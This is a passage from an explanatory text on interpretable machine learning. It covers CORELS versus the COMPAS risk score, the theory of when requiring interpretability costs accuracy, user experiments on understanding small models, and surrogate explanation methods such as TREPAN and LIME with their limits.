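- **Different orders of the same conditions.** Two partial lists with the same conditions match the same people overall, so the program keeps only the order with the lower minimum score.
- **Unavoidable mistakes.** If people with identical features had different outcomes, any model must get some of them wrong. The program adds these mistakes to the minimum score in advance.

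On the re-arrest data, CORELS typically found the best list within seconds and took about a minute in total to prove that no other list was better. Without the check for unavoidable mistakes, it ran out of memory after more than two hours. The check works well because the data are noisy, so noise can make the search easier as well as make simple models more competitive.

The proof covers only lists built from the chosen conditions and scored on the training cases with the chosen λ. Finding longer lists also takes much longer. When Angelino and colleagues used New York police data to predict which searches would turn up a weapon, their algorithm took 0.6 seconds with λ = 0.04, which gave two rules, and almost half an hour with λ = 0.0025, which gave six to ten.

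### Three rules against a commercial score

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in decisions about bail and parole. Its formula is secret. Angelino and colleagues compared it with CORELS on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. In most of the ten rounds, CORELS produced this list or an equivalent one:

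1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

In the remaining rounds, the list had one more rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS if a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as predicting re-arrest. The difference is well within the variation between rounds. Always predicting no re-arrest would be right 54% of the time, so neither is especially accurate.

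This comparison is often cited against the trade-off assumption, but COMPAS is a poor example of a complex model. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. The result shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on data about people in the same county.

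Angelino and colleagues' comparison with other learning methods is more relevant. They trained eight, including random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The black boxes ran on default settings and used only a few features, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with tuned models would be. CART and C4.5 also matched CORELS, so searching for the best list did not noticeably improve accuracy, though it did produce a very short list and a proof that no list scored better in training.

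A model with few inputs leaves less room for data-entry errors, a practical advantage that test scores don't measure. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin points out that staff make mistakes when entering them. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error.

The list may not be fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black people than for white people. CORELS never used race, even when Angelino and colleagues included it as a possible feature, but black people in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. Anyone reading the list can see that age and prior offences produce the difference, and can argue about whether a court should use them.

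### When requiring interpretability costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, asked what happens when people accept only interpretable models, whatever they mean by "interpretable". Their one requirement is that the interpretable models are a subset of a larger class. A model's expected error on new cases then has two parts:

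- **Approximation error** is the error of the best model in the class. Restricting the class can never lower it.
- **Estimation error** is the extra error from choosing a model on the basis of limited data. Restricting the class often lowers it, because there are fewer ways to fit coincidences.

Requiring interpretability costs accuracy if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls. The usual bound on estimation error halves when the number of training cases quadruples. Suppose the errors themselves follow this pattern, with approximation errors of 10% for the full class and 13% for the interpretable models (all invented):

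| Training cases | Full class | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 6 = 16% | 13 + 2 = 15% |
| 4,000 | 10 + 3 = 13% | 13 + 1 = 14% |
| 16,000 | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5% | 13 + 0.5 = 13.5% |

The same restriction improves accuracy with 1,000 cases and reduces it with 16,000. With unlimited data, only the approximation errors remain, and the interpretable models are three points less accurate. Studies that disagree about whether there is a trade-off can therefore both be right, and a result from a small dataset may not hold for a larger one.

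Low noise further favors complex models. If the full class contains a nearly perfect model, quadrupling the number of cases can cut the bound on the class's estimation error to a quarter, rather than a half. Simple models then lose much of their advantage in estimation, which is another reason to expect a large loss from using them on images.

Requiring interpretability can also make learning slower, even when a perfect readable model exists. Take the two rules for the invented diseased plants: "canker and wet weather" or "dry weather and spotted leaves". The same condition can be written as a list of requirements that a diseased plant must meet:

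- canker or dry weather
- canker or spotted leaves
- wet weather or spotted leaves

Three rules with five conditions each can turn into 125 requirements, which are much harder to read. But a computer can learn the requirements quickly by starting with every possible one and crossing out those that some positive case fails to meet. No method can find three short rules directly and quickly for every dataset unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. However, learning the requirements may take more training cases, because the number needed grows with the cube of the number of features, rather than in proportion to it as for the short rules.

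Dziugaite and colleagues assume that people decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training data. Their analysis doesn't cover what experts often do, which is to read a fitted model and reject it if it looks wrong, as they might with the asthma rule. The analysis also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Lin and colleagues note that models with nearly the same accuracy where they were trained can perform very differently elsewhere, and that a simple model in the Rashomon set won't always perform best there.

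## Experiments on whether people understand small models

Programs that search for readable models usually count leaves, rules or conditions, and many researchers treated that count as a measure of comprehensibility. The designers of ICRM, a rule-learning program from 2013, wrote that it would minimize the number of rules and conditions to "maximize the comprehensibility of the classifier".

Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a counterexample from the cartoonist Randall Munroe. The shortest directions for a route might be to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents, but few drivers could follow such directions.

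Around 2011, researchers began to test whether such counts of a model's size match how well people understand it. Some asked people to work out what a model would predict. Others asked which of two models people preferred, or watched whether people followed a model's advice and noticed its mistakes. Small size helps people work out a model's predictions far more than it helps with the other tasks.

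### Working out a prediction by hand

Huysmans and colleagues compared decision trees, rules and decision tables in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid. In the kind they favoured, exactly one entry applies to each case. Business students who had never used any of the three formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent.

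*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that smaller models tend to be easier to understand, and suggested that models beyond some level of complexity are of little practical use. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study.

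The advantage of tables shows that layout matters as well as size. A later online experiment with 338 people varied only how rules appeared on the screen. People worked fastest, and were no less accurate, when the same feature always appeared in the same column and a graphic showed each condition.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations needed to run a model on one case instead of measuring the model's size. They asked 1,000 people to do two kinds of task: run a model themselves, and, given its prediction for one case, work out what it would predict after a small change. With the flu model, for example, someone who knows that the predicted risk for an old, vaccinated person is 12% only has to remove the vaccine's effect to get 15% for an old, unvaccinated person. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the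 number of operations rose.

To find out whether a tree's size or the work per prediction matters more, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the two separately. Their trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, using features such as feathers and number of legs. Most of the trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Sixty-nine researchers, staff and students did the first task below, and 52 of them did all four:

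| Task | Right answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as a bird that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

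How deep into the tree a person had to read to answer the question mattered most. In Quinlan's weather tree, that depth is one test for an overcast morning and two for a sunny one. On the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which only the depth changed. Greater depth significantly increased the time taken in 13 of them and the difficulty people reported in 16. It had no effect on accuracy, because nearly everyone got these questions right. The number of leaves also made a difference, but only when the question was not trivial.

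This result supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work a single prediction takes. The experiment is a limited test of that distinction, because a tree with 11 leaves is still small and no participant had to use one with a thousand.

The trees in the task in the table's last row were small, with 3, 5, 7 or 11 leaves, but people still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The tasks differ in more than one way, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that someone can classify cases with a tree almost perfectly and still miss what it implies about a class. Data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%, while on the simple classification task the experts led by only a few points. Piltaver and colleagues warn that experiments with students alone may therefore give biased results, and both of the 2011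 studies used only students.

### Following a model's advice and catching its mistakes

Most people who consult a model want to know when to rely on it. They don't want to calculate its predictions themselves, since a computer can do that. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether a small, visible model helps people judge when to rely on it.

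The task was to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Most also had the help of a linear model, which the researchers presented in one of four ways:

| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses two features | Small and clear | Small black box |
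| Model uses all eight features | Large and clear | Large black box |

Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and the researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception described below. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from the presentation, not the quality of the predictions.

In the first experiment, 998 people had a model and 252 did not. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

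People who saw the small model's two coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, with larger errors on average than people who saw none. Eight coefficients are few for a statistical model, but they were apparently too many for members of the public who had to work through 12 apartments.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates differed from the model's predictions by about as much whether they had the small, clear model or the large black box. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. People reported slightly more confidence in the small, clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their estimates, and the difference in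 confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

The last two apartments were chosen so that the models would price them badly. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One of the apartments was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the models added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would pay. People who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients should have helped them notice the error.

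The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here the two models gave different predictions, both too high, so the researchers compared people's estimates with the actual price. People with no model came closest, people with a black box came next, and people who saw the coefficients did worst.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused everyone. The results were much the same. The third gave a different answer. This time 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew that a model existed, and then had the chance to revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

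weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, learns that the model predicts $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of one third. People gave the small, clear model no more weight than the large black box. Whether the researchers called the black box a model or a human expert made no difference either. This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the two bad predictions.

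Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the difference. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they overlook its odd layout. Guessing the model's prediction first may also have influenced people's own estimates. Those who knew the small model's coefficients could work out its inflated prediction, and they then had that figure in mind when they made their own estimate. Those with a black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low and had a lower figure in mind. In the third experiment, everyone had their own first estimate in mind instead.

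The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. Seeing the coefficients still made people worse at correcting the model, so the guessing step can't be the whole explanation. But half the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had drawn attention away from the apartment.

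Showing people the coefficients made them worse at catching the model's mistakes. The number of features had no strong effect on whether they caught them, even though people could predict the smaller model better. The researchers therefore used only the two-feature model in the last experiment.

Reading a model can still reveal its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the fault with the bathrooms by looking at the coefficients, and they say that designing the traps would have been much harder with a black box. Like Caruana's team with the pneumonia model, they studied the model at leisure before anyone relied on it. Their participants, by contrast, were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50. The experiments are evidence against showing a model's workings by default to people who are using it case by case, and the researchers suggest hiding the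 details until someone asks for them.

The results also come from one kind of model, one task and members of the public. Doctors with a readable model of their own patients might behave differently. Some details may have worked against the models. Participants saw six features that the two-feature model ignored, which may have made it look crude. The eight-feature model subtracted money for extra rooms because it already counted bedrooms separately, and some people may have taken that for an error.

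### Which models people prefer

Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked students which of two models they found more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues put the number of students at 50, and Fürnkranz and colleagues at 100. The models came from three tree-growing programs and three rule-learning programs. Students found trees more understandable than rules. They preferred smaller models when the subject was contact lenses, but larger ones when it was labour negotiations.

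Allahyari and Lavesson thought prior knowledge explained the difference. The students would probably know something about jobs and wages, so extra steps helped them follow the reasoning, whereas extra steps about contact lenses only gave them more to take in. Piltaver and colleagues suspect instead that the simplest trees contradicted what the students already knew. Either way, how understandable a model seems depends on the reader's knowledge as well as the model's length.

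Specialists can also find a model too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 report by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision-tree program for that reason. The experts preferred a method that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, with a weight for every feature.

A rule can identify something without describing it well. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from the other animals in a zoo, but a reader learns more about elephants from a rule that also mentions their size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to know whether people find longer rules like this more plausible, meaning more acceptable as an explanation.

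One experiment used 158 pairs of computer-learned rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. Each pair had a short rule and a long rule that applied to a similar number of cases. People recruited online said which rule in a pair they found more plausible and how strongly, giving 1,002 judgements in all. They tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and cities, and length made no clear difference for traffic and films. The results therefore did not support the idea that shorter rules are generally more plausible.

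The preference for longer rules may partly be a mistake in reasoning. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounded like a feminist, and 85% of people then thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, an extra condition can make a rule sound more like the thing it describes without making the rule more likely to be right.

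Some people may also read "and" loosely, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", where a guest need not be both. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with test questions that only someone who read "and" strictly could answer. The preference for longer rules lost statistical significance for cities. It remained for mushrooms, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between length and plausibility, though that figure comes from only ten pairs of rules.

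These judgements reflect how persuasive a rule is, and people can be persuaded by a bad rule. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which participants could follow the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. A longer rule that sounds better may be harder to reject when it is wrong, which would make it harder to check a model by reading it, but the experiment did not test this.

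### Learning from a model, and the names inside it

People can learn how a small model works without setting out to study it. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. People with the small, clear model gave estimates closer to its predictions, apparently because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments. Whether this helps depends on the model, since they would have learned the faulty price for bathrooms just as easily.

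Michie's ultra-strong criterion asks for this kind of learning, and the chemistry students who read Metagol's four rules met it. In the family-relations experiment, Muggleton and colleagues also looked at a way of shortening a program that can make it harder to read. Some learning programs invent an intermediate concept and give it an arbitrary symbol. Suppose a program has to define "grandparent" using only "father" and "mother". It can write four rules, one each for a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. Or it can invent a relation *p*:

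- X is *p* of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is *p* of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is *p* of some Y and Y is *p* of Z.

The second version has three rules instead of four and four conditions instead of eight, but the reader has to work out that *p* means "parent". Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on both the complexity of the program and the presence of such anonymous symbols. Counting rules or conditions would not reveal the effect of these symbols, and it did not reveal the value of the eight concepts that Shapiro's chess expert named.

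Even a short explanation can be hard to act on if it uses features people don't understand. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her "income" was below 40,000 and her "character" was too low, she can act only on the first reason. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg et al., 2025) introduces a questionnaire for finding features like "character" in tables of data. People rate each feature on eight or nine five-point items, which cover whether they understand what it is, how someone would measure it, and how it relates to the outcome.

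Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used the ratings to choose features for two models. One predicted which customers would leave a telephone company, and the other used medical measurements to predict who smokes. The researchers picked the ten most predictive features, then kept the five that people had rated most understandable. They compared the result with a model that used the five most predictive features, and report that classification performance stayed high.

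So a designer can sometimes make a model's contents more familiar without making the model smaller or much less accurate. The experiment can't show whether anyone understands the new models better. Choosing the five best-rated features out of ten is almost certain to raise the average rating, and the researchers left testing the models with readers for later work. The ratings are also people's own opinions of their understanding, from volunteers who were not necessarily customers or patients. Such opinions can be wrong. In another user study, people saw things in explanations that were not there, and were overconfident when they did.

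### Measuring accuracy and explainability together

None of these experiments tests the trade-off assumption directly, because none compares people's understanding of an accurate black box with their understanding of a less accurate readable model. In 2022, researchers tried to make this comparison on two real public policy problems. They measured each model's accuracy, and measured its explainability by testing, among other things, whether its intended users could anticipate its output and name its most important feature. They also asked the users how well they thought they understood the model.

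They found no direct trade-off. People sometimes understood black boxes as well as they understood models that researchers call interpretable. The team suggested that this was because supposedly interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and because extra information about a model can confuse people, as also seems to have happened in the apartment experiment.

This result undermines the trade-off assumption. The benchmarks had tested whether readable models are less accurate, while this study tested whether people find them easier to understand. But the result gives no general reason to prefer a black box. Someone can learn to predict a model's output, or to name its main feature, without knowing how the model combines its features. Neither ability would have helped anyone discover that a pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign.

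## Using a simple model to explain a complex one

The assumption that accurate models had to be complex also led researchers to a second strategy, which was to keep the black box for making predictions and fit a readable model to its outputs. Breiman's money manager did this when he showed clients trees that imitated his neural networks. The readable model is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is how well a model's outputs match what really happened.

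Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, argues that people who want to understand a model may still have reason to use a neural network, because networks predict better than trees or rules on some problems. Researchers then had to translate the trained network into something readable, which they called rule extraction. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on it. The first method appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined but has recently revived.

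### Reading the weights

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and turn the total into an output. Hidden units lie between the features and the final prediction. "Decompositional" methods of rule extraction use each unit's weights to turn it into a rule, then combine the rules. "Pedagogical" methods derive rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone, without using its weights.

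In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik give an example of reading a network's weights. A unit called Z has seven yes-or-no inputs and switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1.

1. Group similar weights and replace each with its group's average, which gives 6.1 for the large ones and 1.1 for the small ones.
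2. Drop any group that can't affect the result. One large input and all four small ones total 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too little. Two large inputs total 12.2, which is enough without any help. The small inputs therefore never matter.
3. Write down what is left: if at least two of A, C and F are true, then Z is true.

On two DNA problems, the extracted rules predicted new cases at least as well as the networks. One network had 3,000 connections, and Towell and Shavlik admitted the rules from it were "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network.

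Their method worked only on networks they had built from experts' rules, so that each unit started with a known meaning. Craven explains that in an ordinary network, one concept may be spread over many hidden units, and one hidden unit may contribute to many concepts. A rule for a single unit may then mean nothing to a reader. Such rules also ignore the values units can take between on and off.

Some researchers instead proposed rules for the whole network and tested each one against it. But a rule can require a yes-or-no feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so *n* features allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

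### TREPAN: learning a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem with an unusual advantage. A program that learns about patients has only the patients in its records, but a program that learns about a network can ask the network to classify any case it likes. Their program, TREPAN, works like this:

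1. **Relabel the training cases.** The program runs every training case through the network and records the network's prediction in place of the true outcome.
2. **Generate more cases.** Before it chooses a test for a branch, the program needs at least 1,000 cases that reach that branch. If there are too few, it invents more by drawing a value for each feature at random, with common values more likely. The invented cases must satisfy the tests higher up the path. The network labels these cases too.
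3. **Choose a test.** The program finds the best test of a single feature, much as C4.5 does, and then tries to extend it into a test of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions".
4. **Check the new branches.** If the network gives almost all the cases on a branch the same label, the branch ends in a leaf. Otherwise it joins a queue.
5. **Split the most promising branch in the queue, and repeat.** The program stops when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 tests.

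The most promising branch is the one with the highest value of

share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

For example, a branch that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A branch that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05, so it goes first.

Generating cases makes up for a weakness of ordinary tree-growing programs, which have to choose the tests near the bottom of a tree from very few cases. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with C4.5 trees grown from the true outcomes:

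| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in C4.5's tree | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

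The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On heart disease, the network was 13.5 points more accurate than C4.5, and TREPAN's tree was 10.8 points more accurate. On protein-coding DNA, the network's advantage over C4.5 was 3.8 points, but the tree's was only 1.1.

These results count against the assumption that motivated the work. An extracted tree is itself a readable model, so part of the accuracy that seemed to be sacrificed for readability was really lost because of how C4.5 grows trees. TREPAN's more flexible tests don't explain the gain in accuracy, because another program that used them but learned from the true outcomes was less accurate than TREPAN on every dataset.

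However, Craven chose datasets that favoured networks, since there is little point in extracting a tree from a network that predicts no better than a tree. Craven and Shavlik also made the Congress problem harder by removing one vote, on doctors' fees. Holte's one-feature rule had done better with all the votes available than the network did without that one.

The trees are also harder to read than the number of tests suggests, because one test can contain many conditions. The ten tests for protein-coding DNA contained 36 conditions in all. For promoters, TREPAN's tree had fewer tests than C4.5's but about twice as many conditions. Craven's thesis includes a later tree for protein-coding DNA that has only two tests, one of which is whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by size and did not test the trees on readers.

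TREPAN needs only the black box's predictions, so it works on other kinds of model too. Craven applied it to groups of 20 neural networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines, and TREPAN reached a fidelity of 89.3%.

### LIME: explaining one prediction at a time

Craven suspected that for many problems no short description could match a network perfectly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set themselves an easier goal. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), imitates a black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. For a piece of text, it works as follows:

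1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Ask the black box for its score on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using only a few words, and show the user those words and their coefficients.

In symbols, let *f* be the black box, *x* the case to explain, *z* an altered copy of it and *g* a simple model from a class *G*. LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

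*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The closeness weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. For the linear models above, it is zero if the model uses no more than a chosen number of words, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose a spam filter gives a two-word message, "free prize", a score of 0.9. There are four possible versions of the message (all numbers invented):

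| Version | Black box's score | Closeness weight | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free prize" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "free" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| "prize" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Empty message | 0.10 | 0.1 | −0.30 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at −0.30 and adds 0.58 for each word. From this the user learns that both words count equally towards spam, but not that they matter mainly in combination. Deleting either word lowers the real score by 0.7, and deleting the other as well lowers it by only another 0.1. The coefficients also depend on the closeness weights. If all four versions counted equally, each word would add 0.40 instead of 0.58. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several such sources of uncertainty.

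Ribeiro and colleagues showed that even rough explanations can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages in an online group about atheism from messages in a group about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-back messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate on the original test (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

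In another experiment, they deliberately trained a model to rely on snow to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw the parts of each picture that LIME highlighted, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

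### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that explaining a black box with a surrogate model is a mistake when the stakes are high. A surrogate that always matched the black box could replace it, and one that doesn't is sometimes wrong about what the black box does. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether her case is one of them.

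Suppose a bank's black-box model assesses 1,000 applicants and refuses 100. The one-line surrogate "approve everybody" agrees with the model about the other 900, so its fidelity is 90%. But it is wrong about all 100 refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee similar accuracy either. If the black box gets 850 of the 1,000 right, a surrogate with 90% fidelity could get anywhere from 750 to 950 right, depending on which model is right when they disagree.

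A surrogate that matches every output of a model may still compute those outputs differently. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS risk scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after adjusting for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a linear model can use race to compensate for nonlinear relationships that it can't represent. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

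An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

The first half of Rudin's argument holds for a surrogate of a whole model but not for explanations of single cases. A program can compute exact sufficient sets of features for a decision tree, and each set can be far shorter than the tree. Rudin also accepts that a large logical model can have a short explanation for each case. An explanation of a single case can therefore leave out parts of the model without being wrong. LIME's explanations aren't guaranteed to be correct, however, because they are approximations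 fitted to a sample.

### What an imperfect explanation is still good for

One reply is that some black boxes perform better than any interpretable model. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she mostly had tabular data in mind. Interpretable models perform much worse on photographs and language, so the alternative to an imperfect explanation there may be no explanation.

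A simple model that explains a complex one is probably most useful for debugging. A developer who suspects that a model relies on message headers can delete them and retrain the model to check, so she loses only some time if she is wrong. Rudin comes close to conceding this. She describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in images from one type of machine, and says that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed the problem. But explanations can miss such faults, so finding nothing suspicious does not show that the model is sound.

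Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can help doctors without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people still find those reasons useful. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points better at identifying lung lesions when they also saw highlighted images. The radiologists became more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But the paper also reports studies in which explanations made people rely too heavily on a system, or made people and systems perform worse together than they did without explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a similar view and recommends testing explanations and limiting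 their use.

Another proposed use is to help people contest decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "if you had $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan". The explanation can be exactly true even if nobody understands the black box that made the decision, and the applicant can act on it. Rudin objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person to make. A counterfactual explanation also doesn't show whether the bank had a good reason to refuse the loan, which the applicant would need to know to challenge the decision.

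### How reliable the explanations are

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had come across such conflicts in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online study, practitioners either resolved a conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

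Researchers agree that a faithful explanation should represent the model's behaviour accurately. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that their tests measure different things, so comparing an explanation with the model doesn't settle whether it is faithful. The paper applies this point to a US bank's proposed method for choosing which reasons to give people it refuses credit. In that case, the choice of test is partly legal and ethical.

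Fidelity is one such test, and a method can do well on it but badly on another. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with a method that chooses from a more restricted set of linear models. LIME had higher fidelity, but its "relevance error" was larger on 15 of 16 datasets, including a credit approval dataset where it was six times as large.

Results also vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests LIME alongside SHAP, a popular method that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. On Californian house prices, both methods failed the faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine quality, LIME failed it 20% of the time and SHAP 26%.

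Some of the trouble is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The two kidney tests from the discussion of linear models show why. One accurate model may rely mostly on the first test, and an equally accurate one mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes when the hospital switches between them, so it isn't stable. Using the same ranking for both makes it wrong about one of them, and leaving the two tests unranked makes it incomplete.

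*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about how a model behaves, such as what would happen if a feature changed slightly. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the refused applicant, that could mean rerunning the model with a range of debts.

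A faithful explanation still describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a model can predict reliably without working the way the world does, so even a perfect explanation of the model can only suggest hypotheses about the world. This limit also applies to readable models, as the asthma rule showed.

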